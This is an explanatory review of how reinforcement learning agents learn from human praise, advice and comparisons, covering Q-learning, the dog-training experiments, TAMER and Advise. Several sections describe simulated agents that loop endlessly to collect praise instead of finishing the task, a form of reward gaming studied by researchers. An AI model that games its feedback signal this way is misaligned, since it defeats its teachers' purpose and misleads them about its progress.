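# Human feedback to reinforcement learning agents, and the gap between teacher and learner

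## How a person can help a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. It must discover which actions bring the most reward over the long run without being given the right answers. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, list backgammon, elevator control, helicopter flight and robot soccer among the early successes of the approach.

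Learning by trial and error takes a long time, but people can shorten it. They can praise or scold the agent, suggest actions, show it how to do the task, or say which of two attempts they prefer. The person who does this is the teacher, and the agent is the learner. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, trace the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed teaching a machine much as one teaches a child, and to John McCarthy, who described a program called the "Advice Taker" in 1959. The best-known use today is in language models, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of outputs. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that such choices have become so common that researchers often use "human feedback" to mean only this kind.

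### A robot in a corridor

For example, a cleaning robot might work in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with its charging dock in cell 5. It has two actions, left and right. If it goes left in cell 1, it hits the wall and stays in that cell. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for every other move. Each trip starts in cell 1 and ends at the dock.

The state is the information the learner has when it picks an action, which here is the number of the robot's cell. The learner's policy is the rule it uses to pick, such as "always go right" or "flip a coin."

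The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future reward counts relative to immediate reward. With γ = 0.9, each additional move needed to reach a reward cuts its value by a tenth. A robot that goes straight from cell 1 reaches the dock on its fourth move, so the dock is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 at the start. Without discounting (γ = 1), a robot that wandered for an hour first would collect as much reward as one that went straight there.

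The action value Q(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward if the learner takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. For a robot in cell 3 that otherwise always goes right, the action value is 0.9 for going right and 0.729 for going left, because going left first adds two moves.

The advantage of an action is its value minus the average value the policy gets in that state. For the robot that always goes right, going left in cell 3 has an advantage of −0.171, and going right has an advantage of exactly 0 because the robot already does that. For a robot that flips a coin in every cell, going right in cell 3 is worth about 0.64 and going left about 0.30. The average is 0.47, so going right has an advantage of +0.17. The same move is therefore better than the coin-flipping robot's average but only equal to the average of the robot that always goes right. A teacher who praises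 improvement will gradually stop praising the robot as it gets better, and a learner that assumes steady good behaviour earns steady praise will misinterpret this.

At the start the learner knows none of these values and has to estimate them. The standard tool is the temporal-difference update, which corrects an estimate after every move by using the estimates for the state that comes next. In the version called Q-learning, a robot that takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′ changes its estimate like this:

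Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The max is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in s′, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the error, the new estimate of the move's value minus the old one.

Suppose α is 0.5 and every estimate starts at zero. The robot wanders without changing any estimate until it steps from cell 4 into the dock. Its estimate for going right in cell 4 then becomes 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0 − 0) = 0.5. On the next trip, the step from cell 3 to cell 4 earns no reward, but cell 4 now has an action with a positive estimate, so the estimate for going right in cell 3 becomes 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225. If the robot takes direct trips, positive estimates spread back one cell per trip. Cell 1 gets its first positive estimate, only about 0.046, on the fourth trip.

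Before any of this can happen, the robot has to find the dock by luck. A robot that always took the action with the highest estimate, and broke ties in favour of left, would push against the wall of cell 1 forever. Learners therefore explore, commonly by taking the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random action with some small probability.

In the five-cell corridor, a coin-flipping robot needs 20 moves on average to get from cell 1 to the dock, while a robot that goes straight there needs 4. In a corridor of fifty cells, the coin-flipping robot needs 2,450 moves on average, compared with 49. If every wrong move sent it back to cell 1, it would need an average of 30 moves for five cells and about 1.1 quadrillion for fifty.

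Taylor and Stone call learning a difficult task from scratch "often slow or infeasible". Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) write in *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* that learning time grows with the size of the environment, until finding the best policy becomes impractical. When rewards are rare, it is also hard to work out which of many moves earned them, and Metz and colleagues give this as one reason to involve a person.

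### One mistake, four answers

Suppose the robot turns left in cell 3. A teacher watching can respond in several ways, some of which reveal more about the correct behaviour than others.

| Kind of help | What the teacher does | What the learner can conclude | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | Presses a button marked "bad" | Left was a poor choice in cell 3 | What to do instead |
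| Advice | Says "go right" | Right is the correct action in cell 3 | What to do in the other cells |
| Demonstration | Takes the controls and drives from cell 3 to the dock | Right is correct in cells 3 and 4 | What to do in cells 1 and 2, and what the trip was for |
| Comparison | Watches two recorded trips, 3-2-3-4-5 and 3-4-5, and picks the shorter | The second trip is better than the first | Which move made the difference, and whether either trip is any good |

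If a robot can only go left or right, scolding it for going left is equivalent to telling it to go right. If it has ten possible actions, the scolding rules out one and leaves nine, while the instruction "go right" is as useful as before. Praise has a similar limitation, because another action may still be better than the one called "good."

Demonstration requires the most of the teacher, who has to be able to do the task. Many people who could not land a helicopter would recognise a bad landing. Comparison requires even less, only a preference. Developers usually use many of these preferences to fit a reward model, a function that predicts how a person would score a behaviour.

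These kinds of help overlap, and the terms for them are not settled. Najar and Chetouani separate general advice, which the teacher can give before learning starts ("when the battery is low, go right"), from advice that makes sense only in the situation at hand. They call it corrective feedback when the teacher names the right action after the learner has taken the wrong one. They also use "advice" for everything a teacher can communicate without performing the task, including scolding, and they classify comparisons as evaluative feedback. This is a defensible way to classify what teachers do, but for the learner's purposes it works better to reserve "advice" for signals that specify what to do, because a learner can copy an instruction but not a scolding.

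The table also doesn't account for teachers' mistakes. Bignold and colleagues point out that inaccurate or inconsistent information limits how useful the help can be, and that a learner can do significantly better if it identifies bad information in advance.

### The teacher's signal and the task's reward

The agent receives the reward of 1 at the dock whether or not anybody is watching, because that reward is part of the task. The scolding comes from a person, who may be late, mistaken or absent.

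Bignold and colleagues distinguish external information from what an agent learns from its environment by where the information comes from. Someone who eats berries and falls ill has learned from the environment, whereas someone whose friend warned them off the berries has used external information. They argue against treating the teacher as part of the environment, although this is mathematically possible, because it would needlessly handicap the learner. The learner would have to discover from experience what the word "left" means, when the designer could have built that in.

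Once the designer has separated the two signals, they must choose how to combine them, and the same words from a teacher can lead to quite different behavior depending on that choice. Najar and Chetouani distinguish four places where help can enter: the reward, the action values, the policy, or the single decision the learner is about to make. Suppose the teacher says "good" when the robot goes right in cell 3. The learner could add a bonus to the reward for that move, raise its estimate Q(3, right) directly, or make right more probable in cell 3 and leave the estimates alone. An instruction can act on the single decision by overriding the robot's choice this once.

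Sometimes there is no task reward to combine with human feedback. Metz and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has to put things where its new owners like them. No sensor measures whether the owners are pleased, so whatever they communicate has to define the task. A language model asked to write a tactful letter is in much the same position. If the agent misinterprets its teacher in such cases, it pursues the wrong goal, and further practice will not correct the error.

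### Carrying learning over to another task

In transfer, an agent uses what it learned in one task, the source task, to learn or act in another, the target task. Suppose the robot has mastered the five-cell corridor and moves to one with seven cells and the dock in cell 7. It keeps its habit of going right in cells 1 to 4 and flips a coin in cells 5 and 6, where it has none yet. Its first trip takes 12 moves on average, while a robot that flips a coin everywhere needs 42. Taylor and Stone call this head start the "jumpstart".

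After enough practice both robots will need 6 moves, so the transfer doesn't improve final performance. Researchers also look at the speed of learning, which they usually measure as the time to reach a chosen level, such as the number of trips until the robot averages 8 moves or fewer.

Taylor and Stone find something wrong with each of these measures:

- The head start describes the robot before it has done any learning in the new task.
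- Final performance requires knowing when learning has finished, which is often unclear.
- Time to a threshold depends on who picked the threshold.
- Total reward over the whole run depends on its length, since a slow learner that ends up slightly better will overtake a fast one if the experimenter waits long enough.

A percentage improvement in total reward can also mislead. If the robot with transfer collects 1,000 points and the one without collects 500, transfer has improved total reward by 100%. If both robots receive one extra point at the end of each of 500 trips, the totals become 1,500 and 1,000, and the improvement falls to 50%, though neither robot has changed its behaviour. Taylor and Stone recommend using several measures together.

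When a person guides the agent through a series of tasks, Taylor and Stone think it may be more appropriate to count all the time the agent spent on the source task. Yet most of the transfer methods they surveyed assumed a human guide and left that time out. By the same reasoning, the teacher's hours should be counted too, since a method that saves the robot a thousand moves but takes up a person's afternoon may not be worth using.

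Transfer can also do harm, which researchers call negative transfer. If the dock is moved to cell 1 and the robot starts in cell 5, what it learned before sends it back to cell 5 whenever it steps left into cell 4, and it will never dock unless it explores. An untrained robot would get there in 20 moves on average. The trained robot would have had no trouble if it had learned "go towards the dock" instead of "go right", but the two rules produce identical behaviour in every cell of the original corridor.

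### Two complaints about the methods

In a 2017 study, people told an agent which objects in one task correspond to objects in another. According to the study, existing ways of learning from human feedback ignore transfer between tasks and don't let the person helping see how the agent is learning internally.

The corridor shows why ignoring transfer would matter. A scolding for going left in cell 3 fits both "never go left" and "never move away from the dock", and an experimenter who trains and tests the robot in the same corridor cannot find out which it learned. If researchers mostly test that way, nobody knows whether a teacher would have to start again after the first change to the task. The field's organisation gives the complaint some initial support. Bignold and colleagues list interactive reinforcement learning and transfer learning as separate streams of work, and they describe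 a general lack of collaboration between approaches that use outside information. This is weak evidence, however, since a method can transfer well even if its inventors never checked.

Opacity matters because the teacher can see the robot's moves but not its estimates. *Towards Interpretable Explanations for Transfer Learning in Sequential Tasks* (Ramakrishnan and Shah, 2016) makes a similar complaint about machine learning in general, that people often find the results hard to interpret and have no way to ask the algorithms for clarification. Metz and colleagues agree that effective teaching requires the learner to communicate back to the teacher, though their own framework concentrates on communication from person to agent. Bignold and colleagues allow for a helper who knows nothing about the agent's algorithm or settings. If such a helper watches the robot go right in every cell, they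 have no basis for deciding whether to give it more practice, try a different correction or stop.

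## Feedback treated as reward

The simplest way to use a person's praise and blame is to turn them into numbers and let the learner accumulate them like any other reward. "Good" becomes +1, "bad" becomes −1, and the number replaces r in the Q-learning update. This requires no new algorithm, and the teacher can give feedback with just two buttons.

Several early systems worked this way. Cobot (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001), a program in the text-based chat world LambdaMOO, learned from rewards and punishments that other users gave it. Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) had people train an agent in a simulated kitchen. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) noticed that these projects all seemed to discount future rewards steeply, which apparently nobody had remarked on before. Programmers who write their own reward function rarely set the discount factor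 below 0.9, but Cobot's designers used 0.7 and the kitchen agent's used 0.75. One group that trained a controller for a prosthesis did use 0.99, but its time steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% of its value.

The results were often poor. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) call them "spectacularly disappointing". Citing the Cobot work, they say that such machines often unlearn their early training or pick up unintended behaviour that their trainers fail to notice.

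### A loop worth more than the dock

Suppose the teacher in the five-cell corridor gives +1 for each step towards the dock, including the last one, and −0.5 for each step away. This feedback is the robot's only reward. Docking ends the trip, so the robot gets no more praise afterwards.

In cell 4 the robot can dock, which is worth 1. It can also step back to cell 3, which costs 0.5, and then return to cell 4, which earns another +1. The praise comes one move later, so it counts as γ. A lap is therefore worth −0.5 + γ. It takes two moves, so each further lap counts γ² times as much as the one before:

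value of looping = (−0.5 + γ)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (−0.5 + γ) / (1 − γ²)

| Discount factor | Docking from cell 4 | Looping for ever | Best policy in cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | Dock |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.39 | Dock |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 | Loop |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 | Loop |
| 1 | 1 | No upper limit | Loop |

Looping becomes the best policy once γ exceeds about 0.82. At 0.9, a learner that works perfectly will walk to cell 4 and then go back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever. More practice won't help, because going back and forth collects the most praise.

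A loop like this, which returns the learner to its starting point with a net gain, is a positive cycle, or what Knox and Stone call a "positive circuit". The teacher could break it by increasing the praise for docking, but that praise would have to exceed 2.1 at γ = 0.9 and 24.6 at γ = 0.99, and no finite amount is enough at γ = 1. The teacher could also break it by scolding more harshly. The penalty for a step away would have to be at least 0.71 at γ = 0.9, and as γ approaches 1, this minimum approaches the praise for a step forward. A teacher who doesn't know γ can't work out how large the praise or the penalty must be.

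### People training a virtual dog

The teacher in the corridor example is invented, and real teachers might avoid the trap. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues tested this with a cartoon dog on a board of nine tiles. A path runs from the dog's starting tile in the bottom left corner, up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner. The other four tiles are garden. Participants had to teach the dog to reach the house by the path and keep out of the garden. After each of the dog's steps, they gave feedback with a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to a few treats (+1).

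In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 isolated steps. The steps covered every possible move, and each was taken by a different dog. The researchers then added up the feedback each person would have given a dog that took three steps along the path, cut down through the garden and returned to the start. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, and the average was +1.20, slightly more than a handful of treats.

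People produced this result in two ways. One group of 17 praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Leaving the garden is a correct step, so the circular walk contains four correct steps and only two wrong ones. Another 17 praised nearly any step onto the path, even away from the house, which lets the dog collect treats by pacing up and down. Only one participant gave feedback suited to a learner that accumulates reward.

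People don't usually teach by judging isolated steps by 24 dogs, so in the second experiment 37 people trained a single dog over eight "days". The researchers had fixed the dog's movements in advance. The dog improved over the first five days, performed perfectly on days 6 and 7, and walked the circle on day 8. By then people were giving less praise for correct steps, but 24 of the 37 still gave the circle a positive total, and the average was +0.67.

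### Praise as a message

People may be using praise to tell the learner something rather than to reward it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argued for this explanation in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), where they reanalysed the earlier data and added five experiments.

They compare two kinds of learner. One maximises reward, like the robot that never docks. The other treats each piece of feedback as evidence about which policy the teacher has in mind. It starts with a list of possible policies and a probability for each, and after every piece of feedback it raises the probability of those that would make such feedback likely:

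P(policy | feedback so far) ∝ P(feedback so far | policy) × P(policy)

The corridor has four cells with two actions each, which makes 16 possible policies. Praise for going right in cell 3 is evidence against the eight policies that go left there. The learner doesn't choose actions by how much praise they would earn, so a positive cycle does no harm.

The slider in the dog experiments mixed classic reinforcements, such as a shock or a biscuit, with messages such as "good dog", which might have confused people. Ho and colleagues therefore gave 40 people a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 a purely verbal one. A positive cycle was produced by 36 people using the physical scale and 35 using the verbal one.

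Teachers might also phase out their praise if the dog performed well for longer, and to some extent they do. When 41 people watched a dog perform perfectly for seven days before it walked the circle, the average total feedback for the circle fell to +0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Praise for the individual correct steps also shrank but remained clearly positive. Of the study's results, this one most favours the reward reading. However, a reward-maximising dog would have had many days before then to discover a loop that earned positive total feedback, and might never have produced seven perfect days.

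The most informative experiments used learners that responded to the feedback. In each of three experiments, 180 people trained a learner for ten days, and the researchers told them that their bonus depended on how well the learner later performed alone. The learner was a dog in two experiments and, in the third, a four-year-old boy called Alex who had to reach the bathroom without muddying a white carpet. Four of the six learning algorithms maximised reward, and two inferred the teacher's intended policy.

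In all three experiments, people taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at getting the policy-inferring learners to the goal. The reward maximisers tended to pace along the path and collect praise, and the teachers kept giving it. In the first experiment, the teachers even gave slightly more praise to the learners that planned ahead, which were best equipped to exploit it.

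The reward maximisers could have learned the task. Ho and colleagues also ran simulated teachers that rewarded the dog highly for entering the house by the path and punished it for entering the garden or walking backwards, but gave no praise along the way. These teachers eventually succeeded with all six algorithms. The human teachers' feedback therefore caused the failures, not the ten-day limit.

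This is strong evidence that people do not teach as if the learner were adding up rewards over a long future, but weaker evidence that they use feedback to tell the learner which actions are correct. The people who praised the dog for walking the wrong way along the path do not fit the second explanation neatly. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have been teaching "stay on the path" as a first lesson.

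Teachers may also assume that dogs don't plan ahead. For a completely short-sighted learner, praise has the same effect whether it serves as a reward or as a message. The researchers tried to rule out this explanation by asking whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, and about nine in ten people said it would. But people could believe a dog would like that sequence without believing it would plan a detour to get it.

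The 2017 article by Ho and colleagues gives another argument for the message account, based on what happens when the teacher leaves. In their example, a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences goes on writing them after the mentor stops reading his work, whereas a reward maximiser would stop. Suppose the robot has learned from praise alone that docking from cell 4 is worth 1, and the teacher goes home. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate falls to 0.5 after one unpraised docking and to 0.25 after the next, but teachers usually want the behaviour to last longer.

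### Looking less far ahead

Cobot's discount factor of 0.7 now makes sense, because at that value the corridor loop is worth 0.39 and the robot docks. Knox and Stone tested whether short-sightedness had kept the early systems working.

Knox and Stone first checked that people tend to praise more than they punish. In the kitchen study, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative feedback in the first quarter of the session, when the agent was generally at its worst. In Knox and Stone's earlier data from Tetris and from a task in which a car has to rock its way up a hill, 45 of 46 trainers gave more praise than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers praised more than they punished even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines a game.

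The researchers then took 19 reward models fitted to the car trainers' feedback and had a program maximise the predicted praise at different discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 did. The cars collected more predicted praise than before but failed to reach the top. However, these trainers had taught a fully short-sighted learner and might have behaved differently with one that planned ahead.

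So Knox and Stone ran the experiment live. They recruited people online to teach a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each person trained a robot with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training stopped after the robot had reached the water five times or made 300 moves. The success rate fell steadily as the discount factor rose. Robots with a discount factor of 0 reached the water all five times significantly more often than robots at 0.9 or 1, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily have been chance.

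Under every discount factor, the trainers whose robots never reached the water gave the most praise relative to punishment. Some of the others seem to have adapted by punishing more. One trainer with γ = 0.9 complained that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. With γ = 0.99 or 1, most trainers punished more than they praised. Even so, 35 of the 42 final reward models contained at least one positive cycle, and half of the trainers who mostly punished had created one.

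Each discount factor had only 7 to 10 people, so the precise shape of the decline is uncertain. The evidence for the cycles is stronger, because Knox and Stone could check each reward model for them directly.

Heavy discounting works because stepping back to start a loop brings negative feedback now, and the praise that makes up for it comes later. At γ = 0 the robot compares only the next piece of feedback for each action, which in cell 4 is +1 for docking and −0.5 for stepping back. This assumes that the teacher rates the wrong step lower than the right one. If the corridor teacher gave +1 for every step, as some of the dog trainers nearly did, looping would have a return of 1 / (1 − γ), which is higher than the return for docking at any γ above zero and equal to it at zero.

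A robot with γ = 0 needs more feedback from its teacher. If the teacher praises only docking, a robot with γ = 0.9 can still work backwards to a positive value for going right in every cell, but a robot with γ = 0 learns only what to do in cell 4. Its teacher has to give feedback in every cell before the dock, which means 49 cells in a corridor of fifty. Knox and Stone call this micromanagement. A short-sighted learner also can't improve on the route its teacher has in mind, because it never learns what the route is for, and it did worse when Knox and Stone changed the maze.

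At γ = 0, the learner hardly treats feedback as reward to accumulate. It only predicts how the teacher will judge its next action and picks the action with the best prediction, as Knox and Stone's earlier system, TAMER, does.

### Letting the task continue

Docking is unattractive partly because it ends the praise. Knox and Stone's other remedy was to keep the task from ending. When the robot reached the water, it moved straight back to the start, and the learning algorithm treated the whole session as one long task. In the corridor, a robot that always goes right would then get +1 on every move forever, for a total discounted reward of 10 at γ = 0.9. Shuttling between cells 3 and 4 is worth less.

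Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form with 20 to 23 people per discount factor. Performance was now about the same at every discount factor below 1, and the rate of full success was highest at 0.99. According to them, this was the first time anyone had successfully trained a far-sighted learner on live human reward.

The remedy depends on computing power, however. In the maze, the algorithm recalculated the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per move. Larger tasks have far too many states for that, so practical algorithms concentrate on states near the learner's current position. When Knox and Stone used an algorithm of that kind, the robot took a median of 250 moves to first reach the water, instead of 70. They again attribute the problem to generous praise. Every estimate starts at zero, so praise raises the estimates near the robot above those of the unexplored cells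 around the water. They recommend short-sighted learning for current applications and leave far-sighted learning to research.

### Rewards that make no loop worthwhile

The problem of profitable loops is older than these studies. Engineers often add extra rewards to speed up learning, a practice called shaping, and ran into the same trouble with rewards they had written themselves. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell published a form of extra reward that avoids it. The designer assigns each state a number Φ (phi), called its potential, with a potential of zero for the end of the task. For a move from state s to state s′, the learner receives

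F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This works like height on a hill, where a walker who returns to the starting point has gone down as far as up. If the potential in the corridor is minus the number of moves left, it rises from −4 in cell 1 to −1 in cell 4 and 0 at the dock. Without discounting, each step towards the dock then earns 1 and each step away earns −1, so any loop adds up to zero.

Discounting changes the amounts slightly. At γ = 0.9, stepping back from cell 4 gives a reward of −0.8 and returning gives 1.1, so a lap is worth −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.19. Endless laps are worth 0.19 / (1 − 0.81) = 1, the same as docking straight away.

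The two are equal because the intermediate potentials cancel. Over n moves from a state s₀ to a state sₙ, the discounted extra rewards add up to

γⁿ Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the robot docks, the first term is zero because the dock's potential is zero. If it loops forever, the first term shrinks to zero. Either way the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. The extra reward therefore can't make looping better than docking, and which is better depends only on the task's own reward for reaching the dock.

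Untrained people don't give feedback like this. On the dog's circular walk, the penalties for the two wrong steps would have to cancel the rewards for the four correct ones, so each penalty would have to be about twice as large as each reward. Someone judging steps one at a time has no reason to penalize a step into the garden that heavily, since to them it is simply wrong. The people who praised steps in both directions along the path were even further from this pattern. The 35 reward models with positive cycles in the maze study could not have come from potentials, because Knox and Stone tested for cycles without discounting, where the formula makes every loop add up to zero.

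Even if a teacher managed to give potential-based feedback, with γ below 1 it would give every policy the same total. Such feedback can speed up the learning of a task that already has a reward, but it can't define a new task. From this feedback alone, the household robot that has to learn where its owners like things would have no reason to prefer one place over another.

### Telling teachers what the learner does

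One objection is that nobody warned the teachers. Knox and Stone compared the job to training a dog, explained that rapid key presses sent a stronger signal, and let the teachers practice. They didn't explain that the robot would add up future praise or that it could collect more by repeating a loop. Perhaps a few clear sentences about this would have prevented the problem.

This view has some merit. The simulated teachers succeeded with every learner by following a simple rule of rewarding the goal, punishing mistakes and giving nothing for ordinary progress. People also adjust their feedback without being asked, as the maze trainers did when they turned to punishment.

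But under this rule, a learner that gets nothing for ordinary progress has to find the goal by luck, which is the slow search the teacher was meant to shorten.

A simpler rule is to give only punishment, so that the robot hurries to end the trip. Knox and Stone tested a maze where the trip ended at either the water or a black pit, which was closer to the start. If every move is punished, the robot does best to jump into the pit. To prevent this, the teacher would again have to calculate, this time to find a punishment for the pit large enough to outweigh the longer walk to the water.

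Experience with the learner doesn't reliably teach people the right rule either. The participants in the 2019 study had money at stake and watched their dogs pace up and down for days, but they kept praising them. Ho and colleagues add that positive cycles are a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning.

Neither group compared teachers who had received such a warning with teachers who hadn't, so the objection remains unanswered. A warning would probably help in a maze of 30 cells, where a teacher can see every loop. In a larger task, the teacher would have to foresee loops that nobody has walked yet. Changing how the learner interprets praise seems easier than training every teacher to do that.

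## Feedback treated as a judgement of the action

A learner that treats each signal as a comment on its last move has no reason to walk in circles to collect praise. The best-known algorithms based on this idea are TAMER, Advise and COACH, which differ in how they interpret "good". TAMER treats it as a score for the move, Advise as a judgement that the move was correct, from a teacher who is sometimes wrong, and COACH as a sign that the move was better than what the learner usually does.

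These readings lead to much the same behaviour while a teacher is praising a beginner, but to different behaviour once the beginner improves and the teacher changes how they praise.

### Predicting the teacher's verdict

TAMER stands for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A TAMER learner keeps an estimate H(s, a) of the feedback its teacher would give for action a in state s. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, describe the procedure as a loop. If the teacher has given feedback h since the last move, the learner corrects its estimate for that move. It then looks at its new state and takes the action with the highest estimate. With a separate estimate for each state and action, the correction is

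H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ h − H(s, a) ]

This is the Q-learning update without the term for the next state. Suppose α is 0.5 and the corridor teacher gives +1 each time the robot goes right in cell 3. The estimate for that action rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, but the feedback doesn't change the estimates for cell 2. If the teacher gives no feedback, the learner skips the update, so no estimate changes.

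Treating feedback as a judgement of the action only makes sense if teachers think ahead, and Knox and colleagues argue that they do. Someone who scolds a bad move in checkers does so because it will lose the game later, even if it loses no pieces now. The learner can therefore learn the teacher's judgements from examples, the way a program learns to label photographs, instead of working out long-run value itself. It only needs to rank the actions in each state as the teacher would, without matching the exact numbers.

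Most tasks have too many states to store in a table, so the learner fits a model to features of the situation, which lets it apply praise to similar situations. In Tetris, people trained TAMER learners that cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. Of four methods that learned without a teacher, one cleared 5 lines by then and the others cleared none. But TAMER's performance peaked in the third game, while the strongest of the other methods reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games.

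Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, note that short-sighted learners of this kind tend to overfit, adapting too closely to the situations in which they received feedback.

### Late signals

A person needs time to see a move, judge it and press a button, and by then a fast learner has made other moves. Knox and colleagues looked at how long people in psychology experiments take to search a display and press a button. They proposed dividing each feedback signal among the recent moves according to how likely each move is to have prompted it.

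Knox and colleagues' curve gives no credit to actions in the 0.3 seconds before the feedback, because nobody reacts that fast. For earlier actions, the credit rises quickly and then tails off. For a robot that moves twice a second, the curve assigns about 16% of the credit to the latest move, 55% to the one before, 21% to the third most recent and most of the rest to the fourth. The learner compares the feedback with the same weighted mix of its estimates and corrects each estimate in proportion to its share. They offered the curve as a conjecture and had not tested it against alternatives.

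A more accurate curve for the delay in trainers' feedback would not help when the feedback is about actions the learner has not yet taken. In Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen experiment, 15 of 18 trainers rewarded the agent for an empty bowl or tray that it was facing but had never touched, to encourage it to pick the object up. A TAMER learner would attribute that reward to whatever it had done a second earlier.

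Some researchers want to read the teacher's judgement from brain activity instead of a button press. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes a dip in electrical activity that appears 80 to 300 milliseconds after a person notices an error. Using this signal shortens the feedback delay, but a program has to detect the dip among other brain activity, and it will sometimes be wrong about what the teacher thought.

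### Adding the task's own reward

Learners that use only the task's reward start slowly and often end well, while TAMER learners tend to start quickly and end less well. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get both the quick start and the good finish. Nineteen people had already trained TAMER learners on the task in which a car rocks its way up a hill. Knox and Stone took two of their models, a middling one and the best one, and tested eight ways of giving them to a learner that also received a reward of −1 per time step. Each learner made 500 trips.

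The most effective method changed only the choice of action. In each state the learner took the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + w H(s, a)

and the weight w shrank by 2% after every trip, so it halved about every 34 trips. The model of the teacher never entered the updates of Q. Over the 500 trips, these learners collected more reward than either the ordinary learner or the TAMER learner did alone. Adding the predicted praise to the reward, again with a shrinking weight, also beat the ordinary learner but by less. Giving the learner the prediction as one more input made it worse than having no teacher.

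Another method used the model to build a potential, rating each state by the best feedback available there, but it had hardly any effect. Knox and Stone attribute this to people's feedback showing which action is better in a given state but containing little information about which states are better. This supports the idea that feedback is a judgement of actions, though they acknowledge that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which ignores information about states.

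The starting estimates also mattered. When every Q started at 0, far above the total reward any trip could get, each action the learner tried looked worse than the ones it hadn't tried. The actions the teacher preferred therefore looked bad once the learner followed them. Most of the methods worked better when the estimates started at −120, about the total reward for a competent trip. These results come from one small task, so the ranking of the eight methods may not hold elsewhere.

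### Feedback as evidence

TAMER has no explicit way to allow for a teacher who presses the wrong button. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, dealt with this in 2013 by treating each "right" or "wrong" as evidence about whether the action is correct. Their algorithm, Advise, uses two numbers. C is the probability that a given signal is accurate, and D is the number of "rights" minus the number of "wrongs" that the action has received in that state. If the action was as likely as not to be correct beforehand, then

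P(action is correct) = C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

With C = 0.8, an accurate signal is four times as likely as an inaccurate one, so each "right" multiplies the odds by four. After two of them the odds are 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. Five "rights" and three "wrongs" give the same probability, because only the difference between the number of "rights" and "wrongs" matters. With C = 0.5 the signals carry no information and the probability stays at 0.5.

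Advise also needs a learner that uses the task's reward. The algorithm multiplies the probabilities based on the learner's own experience by those based on the teacher's feedback, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the robot's experience so far puts the probability that right is correct in cell 3 at 0.3, and the teacher has said "right" twice. If exactly one action is correct, the teacher's evidence gives 0.94 for right and 0.06 for left. The products are 0.28 and 0.04, so the robot goes right with a probability of 0.87. With little feedback, or with a teacher it has no reason to trust, the robot mostly follows its own experience.

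Surveys classify Advise differently. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes its signals as labels on the policy, while *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) lists it among the methods that use feedback as reward. The first description fits the formula better, because the learner never adds up the signals it expects from future moves.

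Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher on small versions of two video games, Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored each method on a scale where 0 means no better than learning without a teacher. When the teacher commented on every move and was always right, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while turning the same feedback into rewards scored 0.54 and 0.11. When the teacher commented on half the moves and was right 80% of the time, Advise scored 0.13 in Pac-Man and 0.22 in Frogger, while a method like Knox and Stone's, which biases the choice of action, scored 0.25 and 0.09. When the teacher was right only 55% of the time, several of the other methods did worse than learning alone, but Advise did not do noticeably worse than learning alone.

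The conditions of this comparison favoured Advise. The simulated teacher made mistakes at random with a fixed probability, as the formula assumes, and Advise had the correct value of C. The other methods kept the settings tuned on error-free feedback.

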